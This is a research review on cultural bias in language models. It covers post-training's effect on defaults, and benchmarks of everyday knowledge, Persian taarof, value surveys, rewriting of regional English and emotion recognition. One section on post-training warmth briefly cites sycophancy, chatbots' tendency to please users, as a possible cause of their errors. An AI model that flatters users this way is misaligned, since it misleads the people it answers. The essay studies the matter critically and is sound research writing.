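Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared 12 open models before and after post-training, using English prompts. Normalised entropy, which measures how evenly a model's answers are spread across countries, fell in every model except Gemma-2-9B. For four OLMo models, they could also test partway through post-training. In OLMo-2-7B, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and was 0.64 at the end of training, so nearly all the change came from fine-tuning on example answers.

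The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers seem to have divided each model's entropy by the logarithm of the number of countries it named, and ten of the 12 models named more countries after post-training. A model that mentions a few extra countries once each would then get a lower score without favouring Japan any more than before. Without that division, entropy still falls in nine of the 12 models, but not in the two Gemma models or OLMo-2-32B.

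Post-training may also narrow a model's choices on any subject, not just culture. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly between options chose the same one more than 94% of the time. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on cultural data made answers less varied. A general narrowing would explain why models keep choosing the same country, but not why that country is so often Japan.

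Researchers can sometimes find the source of a model's favourites. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. No one appears to have traced the preference for Japan in the same way.

Other studies also suggest that post-training contributes. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction tuning increased the preference for American answers in every model family they compared. It also tended to make the models treat countries that share a language, such as Spain and Honduras, more equally. Both changes may occur because tuned models gave more answers per question. The more the number of answers rose, the more the preference for American answers rose (a correlation of 0.95).

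In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven pretrained models with their chat versions. They gave the models descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. The pretrained version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, was close to even on China, while its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Pretraining text alone cannot easily explain a change that large.

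The paper's title is still an overstatement. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pretrained models may have had biases that their test didn't reveal. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. And the other three Chinese models ended up close to neutral or somewhat against China.

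The best evidence on pretraining concerns stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. They checked, for example, whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence calling Italians lazy than to one calling them diligent. In a small OLMo model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including during post-training. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text.

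These results seem to conflict with Bladon and Bent's, but the two teams measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which is close to what pretraining teaches, while Bladon and Bent asked the model to choose an answer, which is closer to what post-training teaches. A pretrained model could have learned many associations about China and still be neutral when asked to pick A or B. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-and-answer test, but versions of the model from early in training often failed to give a valid answer.

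Two experiments changed the training data, which makes them better evidence of cause, although neither was about cultural knowledge. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models and fine-tuned each separately on the two models' instruction datasets. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Since the two pretrained models also differed in size and design, the result can't be attributed entirely to their pretraining text.

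*Value Drifts* (2025) reports the other experiment, in which the same pretrained model took on different values depending on the instruction dataset used to fine-tune it. The values changed early in supervised fine-tuning, and later training on preference data changed them little. The two results are compatible because pretraining can matter more overall while instruction data still changes opinions.

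The two explanations are also compatible when the gap is cultural. A model can mention the funeral meaning of white lanterns only if that meaning appeared in its training data, and post-training then affects whether the model mentions it when the user hasn't said where the street is. Instruction data has a smaller share of cultural material, so it contains few examples of this. Naming Taiwan in the question would help show which of the two faults is present.

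Researchers disagree about where defaults come from. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene in pretraining, while Bladon and Bent call for closer auditing of post-training. For assumptions about place, the evidence favours post-training, because the same models behaved differently before and after it. But pretraining plays some part. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that larger models favoured American answers more even before instruction tuning. In the tests by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, models named more countries in languages with more web text, from an average of 38 in Amharic to 157 in English.

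An experiment like Itzhak and colleagues' could help settle the dispute. Researchers could take two open models pretrained on different mixes of text, fine-tune each on the same two instruction datasets, and ask the four resulting models cultural questions with and without a country named. They could also include messages from people in distress, since none of these studies tested how a model responds to someone's feelings.

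## How well do chatbots handle different cultures?

The best chatbots of 2026 can describe many local customs when asked, but they often fail to take them into account otherwise. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ten leading models recognised 83% of local taboos in short questions, but only 50% when the same taboos came up in passing during a larger task. Tests of manners and values also show gaps, although the scores for values depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

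Besides lacking knowledge or assuming the wrong country, a chatbot can stereotype. For example, it might offer condolences to a Taiwanese couple who mention the white lanterns at their wedding, because it has learned to associate white lanterns with funerals and applies that association to everyone. Training it on more text of the same sort could make the stereotyping worse.

A single score can't separate these failures, but comparing a model's answers to different versions of a question often can.

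### Everyday knowledge

BLEnD, from 2024, has about 52,600 questions and answers on everyday life, such as food, family and holidays, in 16 countries and regions. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored up to 57 percentage points higher on one culture than on another. Models usually did better in the local language if it had plenty of text online, but better in English if it had little, as with Amharic. This again suggests that the models have a weak command of languages with little online text.

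CulturalBench tests cultural knowledge across 45 regions, and five people checked each question. In its hard version, a model must judge each answer option separately and get them all right. GPT-4o did this on 61.5% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Models had particular trouble with questions that had several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually eat with, because they tended to choose only one.

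OpenAI's IndQA (2025) covers a single country, India, in more depth, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages. Experts from across India, 261 in all, wrote the questions and the criteria for grading answers. GPT-5 scored 34.9%, but OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest earlier models failed, so the score doesn't show how often GPT-5 would get Indians' everyday questions wrong.

Newer models have replaced all of those. The 83% that Choi and colleagues report for short questions is an average that includes several weak models, so the best ones probably score higher. The gap in knowledge of well-known customs is therefore the one most likely to have narrowed. But none of the ten countries in their test is in Africa or Latin America, and their main languages all have a lot of text online. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well current models serve Amharic speakers.

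### Manners

NormAd, from 2024, tests whether models can judge manners. It has about 2,600 short descriptions of social situations in 75 countries, and the model must decide whether each person's behaviour is acceptable there. Even when the prompt stated the relevant norm, the best models scored below 82%, while people scored above 95%. Not knowing the norm can't explain those errors. When the prompt gave only the country or a general value, models scored below 60%.

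Chatbots are better at judging behaviour than at behaving well. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse offers they may want to accept.

Suppose a taxi driver in Iran stops at the destination and tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." He is showing respect, and he expects the passenger to refuse and insist on paying. He may repeat the offer, and the passenger should then insist again. A chatbot playing the passenger might take the offer literally, thank him warmly and say goodbye. That reply sounds gracious in English, but it leaves the driver unpaid, because he can hardly ask for the fare without taking back his own words.

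Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. Persian manners call for taarof in about 70% of them, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, a chief executive could seem disrespectful for declining a special tea that an employee had brought for everyone.

| | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
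| People who grew up with Persian as a heritage language | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models from 2024 | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians. The models' high scores in the last column probably don't reflect an understanding of when taarof is unsuitable, since someone who took every offer literally would also do well there. Each human group had only 11 people, but the differences between the groups are large.

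These scores understate what the models can do. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 37% to 69%. Giving a small Llama model twelve worked examples raised its score from 37% to 58%. The English scenarios already named Iran as the setting, and removing the name made little difference to the larger models' scores. Naming Iran was not enough to correct GPT-4o's handling of manners, although naming Japan had corrected its answer about the colour of pumpkins. Perhaps models learn facts about a country from descriptions in English, but learn how its people talk mainly from text in the country's own language.

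An automatic politeness checker rated 84% of the Llama model's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met Persian expectations. If a company used such a checker, or raters unfamiliar with taarof, to choose answers for post-training, it could reward replies that seem polite but don't meet those expectations.

### Do models notice where they are?

Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, tested whether models adjust to a cultural setting without being asked about it directly. They collected social media posts in nine Asian languages, removed a name from each post, and compared the probabilities a model gave to local and Western names for the blank. In one Korean post, the writer says they have to try something on a trip to Korea, so the blank calls for a Korean dish or drink rather than lasagna.

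The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the Western name. It should be near 0% for posts like this one, and a model with no preference would score 50%. Four open models mostly scored between 30% and 40%. Their scores were only slightly higher on posts where a name from either culture would fit, so the mention of Korea had little effect.

This could be a failure to use context, but missing knowledge may explain part of it. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Models also did better in languages whose script made up more of their token vocabulary, a rough sign of how much text in that script they were trained on. A weakness of the method is that it multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens, so a name that splits into many tokens is at a disadvantage whatever its culture.

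XL-SafetyBench is closer to how people use chatbots, and it tests much newer models. Its cultural half covers 20 sensitive customs or laws in each of ten countries, with five scenarios for each. In every scenario, a user asks for help with a larger task and unknowingly plans to break a local norm. For instance, a user in Türkiye might mention in passing that they will throw away leftover bread, which people there consider disrespectful. The model passes if its reply points out the problem. Two native speakers from each country chose the final scenarios, and the model that graded the replies agreed with human graders 88% of the time.

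| Model | All ten countries | United States | South Korea | India | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 90% | 89% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 88% | 58% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 87% | 81% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 85% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 79% | 88% | 47% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60% | 84% | 73% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43% | 70% | 44% | 33% | 32% |
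| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 56% | 31% | 14% | 19% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14% | 32% | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | 25% | 11% | 4% | 5% |

Scores vary more between models than between countries. Grok 4.20 recognised a third as many problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both are recent models from large American companies. Eight of the ten models did best on the United States, but the ranking of the other countries doesn't follow how much text each has online. The models averaged 53% on Indonesia, higher than on Germany, Spain or France. Some countries' taboos may be better known or easier to spot, so comparing models on one country is safer than comparing countries.

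Every model did worse on the long scenarios than on the short questions. Both covered the same taboos, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. Some of it may come from how models select what to mention. The test counts only explicit warnings, so a model that replaced chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, with roses might get no credit if it didn't explain why. A user who wants a party schedule may also not welcome a warning about bread. Still, most people would want to know what chrysanthemums signify before giving them as a thank-you present.

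Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries or languages, such as France or Indonesia. Most scored below 15%, and several scored zero. Many of these models are small, so the low scores are weak evidence about the value of local text. But fluency in a language clearly doesn't guarantee knowledge of its speakers' customs.

Language models also seem to make more cultural errors when writing stories than when answering direct questions. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) summarises a study called TALES, in which 108 annotators checked 540 stories that language models had written about people from different parts of India. The annotators found at least one cultural error in 88% of the stories, although models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions about the same material in English. The contrast is weaker than these figures suggest, because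 a story contains many details. If a model got each detail right 77% of the time, independently of the others, a story with eight details would have an 88% chance of containing an error. Comparing error rates per detail would better test whether models do worse in stories than on direct questions.

### Stereotypes

A model can also give the expected answer for a bad reason. In one of the taarof scenarios, a woman offers to pay for a friend's dinner. GPT-4o, playing the friend, correctly insisted on paying but explained that men customarily pay "in our culture". The norm applies to both sexes, and the prompt had not said that the friend was a man. In another scenario, GPT-4o refused a share of a female colleague's lunch, saying that Iranian norms made it inappropriate "given our genders". A test that counted only refusals would have scored this response as correct taarof.

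GPT-4o met expectations in 44% of scenarios when the user was a woman and 31% when the user was a man. Gohari Sadr and colleagues point out that Iranians may use more taarof with women, so part of this difference could reflect actual practice. The reasons the model gave are better evidence of stereotyping than the difference in scores is.

Chatbots also handle religion poorly. Shankar and colleagues found that models rated negative statements about Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones. Training on more text about Muslims would not necessarily help, because much of the existing training text may be hostile or written by outsiders.

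Bias doesn't always favour the West. Naous and colleagues swapped Asian and Western names in otherwise identical sentences and asked models whether each sentence was positive or negative. Llama and Gemma tended to associate the Western names with negative feelings, and Qwen often associated Asian names with positive feelings, particularly in Indian languages.

Stereotyping can also affect whole plots. Rathore describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers, who had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Almost all had the same plot, in which the main character settles a minor conflict in a small community by returning to tradition. A reader might find one such story charming and well researched, and would notice the problem only after reading several.

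### Comparing chatbots with opinion surveys

Questions about values have no agreed correct answers, so researchers compare models' answers with people's answers to surveys such as the World Values Survey, which has covered more than 90 countries since 1981. Some researchers give the model the questions directly, while others tell it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a teacher from China.

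The newest results come from Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. They then compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, a person's match with the model is

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

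The average over all people and questions ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, a difference of 0.09, or almost half a point on a five-point scale. Protestants matched 0.05 better than Muslims and Orthodox Christians. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also matched better. Giving each country the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics hardly changed the differences between countries.

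These results only partly fit the idea that models reflect the people who write most of the web. People on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did, and people who spent almost no time online matched better than average. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and same-sex couples may account for part of the religious difference, because most models either decline to answer them or support equal rights. If developers trained their models to respond this way, the mismatch results from their decision, and adding more Bulgarian text might not change it.

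High scores on this measure are easy to misread because a model can earn them by choosing middle answers. If a country's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always chose the middle option would score 0.76, while a person picked at random from that country would score 0.68. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest scores and the smallest differences between countries, both tend to answer near the middle. Wightman and colleagues checked how a model that always chose the middle would score, and concluded that middle answers don't explain their main findings, though they may affect the results for these two models.

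Newer models do not clearly show the gap closing. Neither the average match nor the spread between countries changed much from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 or from DeepSeek V3 to V4. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the average match rose from 0.70 to 0.75 and the spread fell by about a third, but answers nearer the middle could explain much of that change.

The gaps look wider outside Europe. Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise an earlier study of seven models and 64 countries, in which the models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. Shankar and colleagues found that models generally matched public opinion in Asia on broad social issues but not on religion, especially the views of religious minorities.

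A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of which country's people it matches. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models favour harmony. This finding is compatible with Qwen3-4B's poor match with Chinese respondents, because a model can favour harmony more than American models do and still differ from Chinese people on most other questions.

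Telling a model whom to represent doesn't reliably help. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales. In *Aligned but Flattened*, six small open models played survey respondents from 14 countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, real respondents from different countries differed by 37.9, while the simulated ones differed by 18 to 31. Training on real survey answers made every model match people better, but cut those differences to below 11. The models had learned to give the most popular answer more often, which improves the average match while hiding how much people disagree.

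### How much do the scores depend on the format?

Critics argue that many of these results come from how the questions are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

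They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they offered four options, each favouring one of two countries, GPT-4o's choices produced a ranking of the countries. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

The way a model generates its answers can matter just as much. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured how far the survey answers of four small models were from those of people in several countries. On this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning before answering, it was 0.022 from Americans if its answers were sampled with some randomness. If it always chose the most likely next token, it was 0.188 away, further than any real country in the comparison.

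Libovický also checked whether a model's answers correlate with each other the way people's do. In many societies, for example, people who want religion to play a larger role are also more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the Mistral setting whose average answers were closest to people's, the correlations differed more from the American ones than any two countries' correlations differed from each other. A model can therefore match a country's average answers without reproducing how people's answers there are related.

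Khan and colleagues write that their work does not show survey-based evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid", and recommend that researchers commit to a method before seeing the results. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) varied the presentation of factual and opinion questions for four families of open models and measured how often each model kept to its most common answer. Rewording the instructions had little effect, with 94% consistency on factual questions and 89% on opin
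questions. When the order of the options changed, consistency was only 49% and 33%. Factual tests such as CulturalBench are therefore vulnerable too, but researchers can check the models' responses against a correct answer.

Researchers can deal with much of this by rotating the options, asking many times and reporting the spread. Wightman and colleagues asked many times but kept the survey's original order. Their ranking of countries and groups is still more believable than the scores, because models from four companies produced similar rankings despite giving different answers. However, option order could have affected all ten models in the same way.

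### What happens to people's writing

Chatbots also affect how people express themselves. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural topics, with and without suggestions from an AI autocomplete tool. According to Rathore's summary, the suggestions raised the similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. Nearly all the change came from Indians writing more like Americans. Neither corrected grammar nor the loss of explicitly cultural words explained it, so the Indian participants' style seems to have changed too.

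The shift is modest, and a similarity score doesn't measure whether the writers minded. But the experiment is stronger evidence of an effect on people than any test of a chatbot alone, because it compares writing with and without the tool. It also suggests how a gap could reinforce itself. If Indians publish text that sounds more American, the next models will learn from it.

Rewriting tools have a more direct effect. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested five small open models by asking them to make texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English more professional and grammatical, with American texts for comparison. For example, the Indian request "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly", which keeps the task but loses the deference in "kindly".

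The models removed 53% of the regional expressions tracked in the paper. They removed 72% of those that express politeness or social position, such as "respected sir", but only 37% of distinctive vocabulary. The paper's headline figure for loss is lower, at about 10%, apparently because it averages over all the texts, many of which contained no such expressions.

Some of these changes may be what the writer wanted. An engineer in Chennai might be glad to lose "do the needful" when writing to a client in Toronto, but not when writing to a senior colleague in Delhi. The models were asked for a "professional" text without being told who would read it or whose idea of professional to apply. Navneet and colleagues didn't ask speakers of these varieties to judge the results, and didn't test any of the leading commercial models.

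Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the average loss by 29%. But in one model, it also raised, from 8% to 23%, the share of cases in which an expression survived but lost its social meaning.

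## Do chatbots understand and answer feelings equally well across cultures?

Chatbots recognise feelings better in some languages than in others, but the differences don't simply follow how much training text each language or group has. On one test, the leading models did worse in Japanese than in Swahili. On another, all six models misjudged European Americans. Researchers have tested how chatbots reply to feelings less often, and they rarely ask people from the cultures concerned what they think of the replies.

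### One answer for six countries

Belay and colleagues also used CuLEmo, the set of 400 situations on which raters in six countries often disagreed, to test models. They told each model which country it lived in, described a situation and asked how it would feel. The model had to choose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and its answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of that country's raters.

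| Situation | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico | GPT-4, for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your parents arrange your marriage without your input | Anger | Anger | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Anger |
| You did not tip the waiter | Guilt | Neutral | Neutral | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt |
| Someone insults someone's religion | Neutral | Anger | Neutral | Anger | Neutral | Anger | Anger |
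| Someone wears black to a wedding | Sadness | Neutral | Neutral | Anger | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

In six of the seven examples that Belay and colleagues published, GPT-4 gave the same answer for every country. On arranged marriage, it was right about the United States and the United Arab Emirates but wrong about the other four countries. It also got the American answers wrong on religion and on wearing black to a wedding, so it wasn't simply defaulting to American views.

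When the question was in English and named the country, GPT-4 matched the majority on 64% of situations for Mexico, 60% for the United States, 55% for the Emirates, 54% for Ethiopia, 51% for Germany and 40% for India. When the question was in Amharic, its score for Ethiopia fell to 29%. The model plainly had information about Ethiopian feelings that it failed to use in Amharic, which again suggests a weak command of the language.

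The ranking of countries is less informative than it looks, because raters in some countries chose "neutral" far more often than in others. German raters chose it for 87% of the situations. A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore score 87% for Germany, where the best model scored 72%. It would score 58% for the Emirates, higher than GPT-4, and about 50% for the United States. A model's score for Germany probably depends more on how often it answers "neutral" than on what it has learned about Germans.

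Naming the country also improved accuracy less than Belay and colleagues claim. They report that it raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 percentage points, but their tables show 41% without the country and 40% with it. The 21 points seem to come from comparing two different tasks, because GPT-4 scored 62% in Hindi when it only had to tell pleasant, unpleasant and neutral feelings apart. Across the ten models and five local languages for which the tables allow a comparison, naming the country raised accuracy by an average of one percentage point.

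Naming the country had helped much more with factual questions. The country's name may help a model recall a fact about a place without helping it work out how someone there would feel.

### Scenes on which models contradict themselves

The scene with the white lanterns comes from CEDAR, a newer and larger test by Dai and colleagues. It has 1,166 written scenarios and 400 with images, each in seven languages, for 10,962 items in all. The model must choose among 14 emotions, and native speakers of each language supplied the correct answers.

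How the researchers chose the scenarios affects what the scores mean. They started with about 42,000 scenarios that GPT-4.5 wrote in English. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5) then guessed the emotion in each scenario in every language. The researchers discarded scenarios on which all three models disagreed within a language, and those for which the majority guess was the same in every language. That left about 7,000. From each group of similar scenarios, they kept the one whose guesses differed most between languages in valence and arousal. People labeled the scenarios only after this selection.

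CEDAR keeps scenarios for which models predict different emotions in different languages and drops those for which they predict the same emotion in every language. Suppose people everywhere would feel relief in some scenario, but the models predict relief in six languages and surprise in Swahili. The scenario stays in, and any model that repeats the prediction gets the Swahili item wrong. If the models predict anger in every language, the scenario is dropped, even if people in different countries would disagree about it. GPT-4's answers on arranged marriage are errors of this second kind. CEDAR therefore probably has too many scenarios on which models' answers vary by language, and too few on which they give everyone the same wrong answer. Two of the three models used to select the scenarios were also tested on them. The scores can't show how often a chatbot misreads feelings in ordinary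 use.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on the written scenarios, at 47% correct. Random guessing would give 7%. The table shows the percentage correct for four of the 17 models.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Chinese | Swahili | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 53 | 51 | 51 | 43 | 46 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 40 | 50 | 43 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55 | 53 | 48 | 49 | 43 | 38 | 37 |
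| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 34 | 50 | 44 | 48 | 38 | 30 |

Scarcity of text explains some of the results on CEDAR. Several smaller models did very badly in Swahili, including MiniCPM-V 4.5, which scored 8%, barely better than guessing. But scarcity doesn't explain Claude's 34% in Spanish, or why all four models in the table did worse in Japanese than in Swahili, even though the web has vastly more Japanese text.

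Models predicted stronger feelings than people reported, choosing high-arousal emotions such as surprise too often and quiet ones such as contentment too rarely. In the Japanese written scenarios, they chose embarrassment and sadness about 20 percentage points less often than the Japanese raters did.

The language of the instructions can also change a model's score. On the Japanese items with images, an open model called Gemma 3 scored 30% with Japanese instructions, 44% with English ones and 39% with Arabic ones. Arabic instructions add no knowledge of Japan, so the model must already have had some relevant knowledge that it didn't use when instructed in Japanese. Dai and colleagues suggest that writing in a language may activate stereotypes associated with it, or that models reason mostly through English.

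Chatbots' scores may also depend on the language in which a test was first written. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 480 items in both Chinese and English. All nine were better at recognising feelings and reasoning about them in Chinese. GPT-5 scored 63% in Chinese and 54% in English, and its scores on feelings that a speaker was hiding were 58% and 32%. The researchers work in Shanghai and Beijing and describe the English results as a transfer between languages, so they probably wrote the items in Chinese first. CEDAR's scenarios were first written in English, and most models did best on them in English. Translation can easily lose the small cues that reveal a hidden feeling, so some of the apparent cultural gap in these tests may come from translation.

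Newer models have replaced all of these, and there appears to be no published comparison of how well the leading models of late 2026 recognise feelings across cultures. The newer models would probably score higher. The difference between languages could also be smaller, but that is harder to predict because its cause is unclear.

### The puzzle of European Americans

Too little data about a group does not appear to be the main cause of emotional errors. If it were, models should make the fewest errors about the groups with the most data, but they did not in the best test of this, the study of Latin Americans and European Americans by Bhattacharyya and colleagues.

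People in the original survey rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. The six models answered the same questions 190 times each in the role of an American, a Mexican or a Chilean. In every role, all the models rated binding emotions, such as friendliness, higher than self-assertive ones, such as pride, although European Americans had done the reverse.

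The models were right about Latin Americans, but they gave the same answer for everyone, which is poor evidence that they had learned anything about Latin Americans. Three of the six also portrayed European Americans as the more expressive group overall, the opposite of what the survey found.

The models' answers were also least varied for Americans, the group that has probably written the most text in the models' training data. The researchers measured variety with an effective number of ratings, exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of answers that gave rating *i*. A model that always answers 5 has an effective number of 1, and one that uses all six ratings equally has 6. People scored 4.9 for the United States and 5.3 for Mexico and for Chile. The models averaged 2.8 for the United States, 3.3 for Mexico and 3.2 for Chile.

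This is strong evidence against the view that chatbots understand a group's feelings better when they are trained on more of its text. But training data could still cover some situations badly, even for a well-represented group. European Americans write an enormous amount online, but they may seldom write about how proud they felt at a family dinner, and when they do, they may make themselves sound friendlier than they were. Checking for such gaps would require an audit of the emotions in the training data.

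Missing knowledge is also unlikely to explain some of the errors about Latin Americans. The researchers had asked about Mexicans and Chileans in Spanish, one of the best-covered languages on the web, but all six models' answers matched the human results more closely when the questions were in English.

The paper's text classes guilt as a binding emotion and anger as a self-assertive one, but its list of emotions reverses them. If the analysis followed the list, the comparisons of unpleasant emotions are unreliable. The comparisons of pleasant emotions, where the models differed most clearly from people, would be unaffected.

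### Does post-training make chatbots too pleasant?

The main rival explanation is that post-training favours pleasant, sociable emotions. People who compare answers tend to prefer warm ones, so training on their choices makes the chatbot warmer, and it remains warm when it is asked to play a European American.

The survey details fit this quite well. In both groups, friendliness and closeness were stronger than pride and self-esteem, while among unpleasant emotions the self-assertive ones were stronger. For European Americans, the difference among unpleasant emotions outweighed the one among pleasant emotions. The models reproduced the pleasant-emotion difference in every case and the unpleasant-emotion difference in five cases out of six. But they gave friendliness and closeness so much weight that the binding emotions were stronger overall.

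To explain this result, post-training would have to favour emotions that are both pleasant and sociable, because a preference for all pleasant emotions would include pride and self-esteem. That is plausible for a product designed to be helpful and agreeable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest a link with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to please the user. They also suggest that models may confuse how much European Americans admire a trait with how much they express it. That confusion could come from pretraining text, so the survey result alone doesn't show that post-training is the cause.

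In other tests, the models' errors leaned towards stronger emotions rather than specifically pleasant ones. On CEDAR's written scenarios, GPT-4o chose pleasant, high-arousal emotions 14 percentage points too often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose unpleasant, high-arousal ones 11 points too often, even though both companies train their models on human preferences. On CuLEmo, GPT-4 expected anger about arranged marriages in four countries where most raters had answered "neutral".

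Post-training doesn't always make a model's own writing more cheerful either. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared versions of Google's Gemma from before and after post-training by having both continue the same half-written replies, and found more distress in the post-trained version's continuations. This is only indirect evidence here, because the study measured emotion in the model's own writing rather than the emotions it predicts in people, but it shows that the effect of post-training depends on the developer's choices.

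Post-training probably has little effect on whether a model can recognise emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect emotion from the internal activity of a small Llama model as it read clinical descriptions without emotion words. The classifiers scored 0.988 on the model before instruction tuning and 0.981 after it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If that holds for other models, post-training has more effect on which feelings a chatbot mentions than on which ones it can detect.

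The positivity explanation is therefore plausible for the European American result but weak for emotional errors in general. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested only finished models. Running the same survey on an open model before and after post-training would take little compute and show fairly directly whether the warmth was there from the start.

### From recognising a feeling to answering it

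A chatbot can name a feeling correctly and still reply badly. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) studied both steps by giving four models the same 300 accounts of emotional events while changing only the description of the user. The accounts came from ISEAR, the student survey from the 1990s. The descriptions combined eight cultural regions, four genders and six age groups, and could omit any of these three attributes, which made 315 different users.

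The model first guessed an emotion word that the researchers had hidden. Given "I feel ___ at my brother for breaking my bike", for instance, it would have to fill in "angry". It then wrote a reply to the full account, and a program scored how warm the reply was, how well it interpreted the experience and how far it explored feelings the user hadn't mentioned.

All four models read less emotion into an account when the user was labeled as coming from a "Confucian" culture, a category that covers much of East Asia. In Llama 3, the label lowered the estimated anger by only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the words of the account were identical, and the survey data the researchers used for comparison gave no reason to expect less anger. Overall, the models matched the writer's own emotion only 12% to 18% of the time, though they could answer with any word, so a near-synonym could count as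 wrong.

Stereotyping is clearer in the replies than in the scores. The words "filial" and "piety" distinguished Llama's replies to Confucian users, and "prayer" and "forgiveness" distinguished those to Catholic Europeans. In replies to Confucian, African-Islamic and Latin American users, the models tended to emphasise the culture at the expense of the event, though a student in Seoul whose brother has broken her bike, for example, presumably wants to talk about the bike. Malik and colleagues suspect that models rely on such associations when they have little data about a group, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the stereotyping results from a coverage gap.

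The study's main weakness is that no one from these cultures judged the replies. The scoring program rewards replies that probe for unspoken feelings, which many people would find rude or tiring, so a lower score for exploration could mean that the model had adapted well.

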